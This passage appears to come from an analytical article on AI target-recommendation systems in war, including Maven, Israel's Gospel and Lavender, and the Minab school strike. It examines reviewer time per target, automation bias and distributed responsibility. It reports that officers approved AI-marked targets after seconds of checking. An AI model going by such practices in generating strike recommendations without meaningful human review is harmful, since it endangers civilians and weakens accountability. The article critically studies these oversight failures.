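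Anthropic's language model, Claude, became part of Palantir's system in late 2024. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the war. The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic for refusing to work on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, and by May 2026 it had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over. It is unclear which models Maven uses in late 2026. The crisis simulations showed that models differ in what they recommend, so a reviewing officer who has learned where one model goes wrong may have to start again with the next.

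Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, a Pentagon official said at a conference (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In March, the deputy defense secretary ordered officials to make it a formal program of record by the end of the fiscal year, which gives it a settled place in the Pentagon's budget. The Marine Corps expanded its licenses on October 1 (Vincent, 2026, *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*), and the Coast Guard included the system in its modernization plan in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). NATO has its own version. Many Maven users presumably never choose a target, since headquarters that do other work also use the software.

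### How volume limits review

A few years ago, the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in 2003. If the output was the same, each of the 20 handled 100 times as many targets as each of the 2,000 had. Some of the 2,000 presumably copied coordinates from one system to another, which people no longer need to do. Others read reports and could notice when something looked odd.

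An officer who receives more recommendations in a shift has less time to review each one. In a hypothetical eight-hour shift with no breaks, an officer who receives 100 recommendations has 4.8 minutes for each. If she receives 200, she has 2.4 minutes.

The loss is greater than it looks because she also needs time to understand the recommendation. If she spends three minutes opening the file, studying the image and reading why the software chose the target, she has only the remaining time to check it against another source.

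| Recommendations in eight hours | Minutes for each | Minutes left to check it after reading the file |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.6 | 6.6 |
| 100 | 4.8 | 1.8 |
| 160 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 200 | 2.4 | She can't finish reading |

Doubling the number of recommendations from 100 to 200 halves the reviewer's time per target and leaves her no time for the check. If 5 percent of the recommendations are wrong, the number of mistakes rises from five to ten. If she catches three of the five but only two of the ten, the number she misses rises from two to eight.

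The obvious remedy is to add reviewers, and quick checks would not require many. Spending 4.8 minutes on each of 1,000 targets takes 80 hours, or ten eight-hour shifts, and a force that can strike 1,000 targets in a day should be able to spare ten officers. Spending four hours on each target would take 500 shifts, and few headquarters have that many qualified people. The number of targets therefore affects how thoroughly officers can review each one more than whether they can review it at all.

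The officer could also divide her time unevenly, spending 20 minutes on a building in a town and one minute on a radar on a bare hill. This is sensible, but it depends on the accuracy of the records she uses to sort the targets. If they label a clinic as a barracks, she may put it among the targets she checks quickly.

### The Gospel and Lavender

The Israeli military used a system called the Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) to increase the supply of targets in Gaza. The system searches surveillance data for buildings, equipment and people that appear to belong to the enemy, and recommends targets to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kochavi, who led the Israeli military until January 2023, told the Israeli news site Ynet that it produced 100 targets a day during the 2021 war. He said the military had produced about 50 a year in Gaza in earlier years.

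Lavender is an Israeli military AI system that marks people as suspected militants. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call published testimony about it from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war that began in October 2023. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians. They also said that early in the war, the military checked a sample, found that the system was right about 90 percent of the time, and allowed officers to rely on it without examining the underlying intelligence. According to the testimony, officers mainly checked that the target was a man. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human".

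The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database that cross-references intelligence sources, not a list of people whom forces could attack. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and the military's own directives.

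| Point | The officers' testimony | The military's account | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both systems exist | Yes | Yes, though it calls Lavender a database | Documented |
| What Lavender does | Marks people as suspected militants | Cross-references intelligence about operatives | Disputed |
| Length of the human check | About 20 seconds in some cases | An independent examination, with no time given | Alleged |
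| Error rate | About 10 percent | No figure | Alleged |
| Strikes that followed a wrong recommendation | No total | No total | Unknown |

Part of this dispute is about terminology, since a database that combines phone records, contacts and addresses to show who may belong to Hamas could fit both descriptions. The disagreement about analysts is more serious, but both sides could be telling the truth, because the military described what its rules require and the officers described what they say people did under pressure. Records of how long analysts spent on each target and how often they rejected one would do much to settle the disagreement, but the military has not released any.

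An officer who spends 20 seconds on each name could approve 1,440 names in an eight-hour shift. More time per name would not be enough if the officer only confirmed that the target is a man. If ten of every 100 names the AI system marks are wrong and all ten are men, that check will find none of the mistakes.

Human reviewers can catch errors in AI recommendations by reading the source material. In February 2025, the Associated Press reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of a spreadsheet titled "finals" in Arabic, which software had attached to several people's profiles as incriminating evidence. The officer opened it and found a list of students taking an exam. Approving a profile without opening the file would have taken seconds. The account comes from one unnamed officer.

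### The school in Minab

The best-documented failure of 2026 happened on the first day of the Iran war, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a British group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and 95 wounded, though some other reports give higher figures. As of June, the US military had not formally admitted harming civilians there, but it said the attack "correlated" with its strikes on an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps base. In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes, including in the strike on the school (Lotz, 2026).

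The school stood less than 100 yards from that base and had once been inside its perimeter. Air Force Times reports that satellite images show a wall between them by 2016 and that the school had its own website. US records still labeled the site as military. The Decoder, citing the *Los Angeles Times*, says an intelligence analyst had noticed changes there years earlier, but the people choosing targets missed the analyst's note and the military's systems didn't share data.

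Accounts of the software's role have changed. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* gave a similar explanation. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarizes a fuller Bloomberg report from October, in which people involved in the Pentagon's internal review said that Maven had recommended the site, that some Central Command staff had trusted its recommendations too much, and that the system had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

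These accounts are consistent with one another. People failed to update a record, the software turned the record into a recommendation, and other people approved it. It is not known who approved the target, how long they looked at it, whether they would have chosen the same site without Maven, or whether a language model or some other part of the system proposed it. The Pentagon had not published its findings by late October, and Bloomberg's sources said senior officials planned to hold them back until after the midterm elections.

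More review time alone might not have saved the school. Semafor points out that reviewers working from outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. They needed to check that information against another source, for example by comparing old and new satellite images or searching for the school's name. Specialists in preventing civilian harm might have done this, but according to Bloomberg they did not assess the site, partly because of staff cuts.

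### Distributed agency

Agency is the capacity to make choices and act on them. Ingvild Bode, a political scientist at the University of Southern Denmark, argues that when people use AI to make military decisions, agency is distributed between them and the system, and neither exercises it alone. Officials, journalists and members of Congress have argued over whether a person or AI was to blame for Minab, but Bode's account makes that question less useful.

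The officer reviewing 100 targets in a shift still makes choices, but the software has already narrowed her options, as the convoy software did by showing only three routes. Her rejections may also change which targets it recommends next. The software may both add to and reduce what she can do, since she can now compare reports from a dozen sensors but no longer decides where to look. An account of her role has to include these changes as well as whether she approved a strike.

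This resembles Blaha's joint human-machine intelligence, in which decisions come from two cycles that influence each other. Blaha proposed it as something for engineers to build and expected it to help, whereas Bode describes what already happens and leaves open whether the people involved end up with more or less control.

Bode, Anna Nadibaidze and Qiaochu Zhang applied this concern to real systems in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (2024), a University of Southern Denmark report that reviews Project Maven and the use of decision-support systems in Ukraine and Gaza. The report focuses on systems that leave the final decision to people but influence how they reach it, whereas public debate has concentrated on weapons that fire by themselves.

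US rules have the same gap. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. The directive would apply to a missile that chose its own target, but not to software that chose the same target and showed it to an officer for 20 seconds.

Responsibility does not move along with agency, because a database can't be held responsible in court. Distributing agency therefore doesn't excuse the officer who blames the software, the developer who blames the data, or the analyst who blames the officer for missing the note. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* uses a similar analysis to argue for more scrutiny. It says investigators can't neatly separate "human error" from systems that influence how people process intelligence,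 and it cites the legal duty to take all feasible precautions before an attack. For Minab, that would mean questioning the officer who approved the site, as well as whoever was supposed to update the records, whoever cut the civilian-harm staff and whoever decided how many targets the headquarters had to produce that day.

### Whether such systems protect civilians

The argument for the software is that people working without it make the same mistakes more slowly. An analyst working by hand in 2003 could also have used an old map. Software that combines all the available sources can show an officer that a report contradicts the map, search for signs of civilians in more places than any staff could, and propose a smaller bomb or an hour when a building is empty. The US military once planned to use AI in this way. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm called for using AI tools to lower the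 risk, and the Pentagon hired about 166 people to carry out the wider program, according to Lawfare.

Minab supports part of this argument. Software could have compared satellite images from different years, detected the wall and connected the analyst's old note to the target file. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command has since tightened its procedures and begun using more AI to verify intelligence. A current AI model could probably check 1,000 targets for a school's website, taking a few seconds for each. If it worked independently of the system that proposed the targets, an officer with 4.8 minutes could spend that time on the few targets where the two systems disagreed.

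Critics argue that armed forces have mostly used the time AI saves to strike more targets. If software cuts six hours of preparation to ten minutes, a headquarters could spend an hour on checking and still finish far sooner, but wartime commanders are under pressure to ask for the next list of targets instead. In an interview that Klare cites, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. In September, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

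There is little direct evidence for either side. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined Somalia, where US forces introduced Maven's algorithms in December 2017. It found that civilian harm increased afterwards, and found no evidence that the software reduced it. This weakens the claim that AI has already made US strikes safer, but it doesn't show that AI caused the increase, because the US government also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017 and carried out many more of them. The number of strikes that Maven supported is still classified, so nobody outside the military can compare strikes with and without it.

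Shabibi also describes one case in which the software's role is clearer. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria. According to Katrina Manson's 2026 book *Project Maven*, the software detected a nearby vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed two men and tore off the arm of a third, who said they were farm laborers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. If he was telling the truth, the attack hit civilians. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but it could not identify the people inside. A more sensitive detector presents officers with more such cases, and they must make a judgment about the people involved in each one.

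In the CSET report *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) accept that commanders at the operational level need help combining a lot of information quickly, but they want enthusiasm for these systems balanced by an understanding of their limits. In its summary, CSET stresses a clear scope for each system, thorough training, and continued attention to risks such as biased data and automation bias.

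Of these, scope seems the most useful for managing volume. A headquarters might let officers quickly approve strikes on mobile radars that several sensors detected within the past hour, since a transmitting radar is hard to mistake for a school. For any fixed building in a town, it could require a recent image and a second source before the target reaches the approval screen. It could also cap the number of buildings that one officer reviews in a shift, which would be 16 in an eight-hour shift at 30 minutes each. The cap would slow the campaign, so it would hold only if commanders were willing to strike fewer targets when they ran out of reviewers.

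Maven does not assess whether striking more targets brings a war closer to its end. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a US research institute, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory. Former officials quoted in the same article thought that the systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. Nearly nine months after the first strikes, Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that risked passing through the Strait of Hormuz. Stanley, who had praised the 13,000 strikes as AI "at scale", said in September that the Pentagon did not connect its supply data well enough to prepare for a fight of 90 or 180 days. Software for connecting that data would also give officers recommendations to review, but they would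 have far more time to correct a mistake about spare parts than one about a target.
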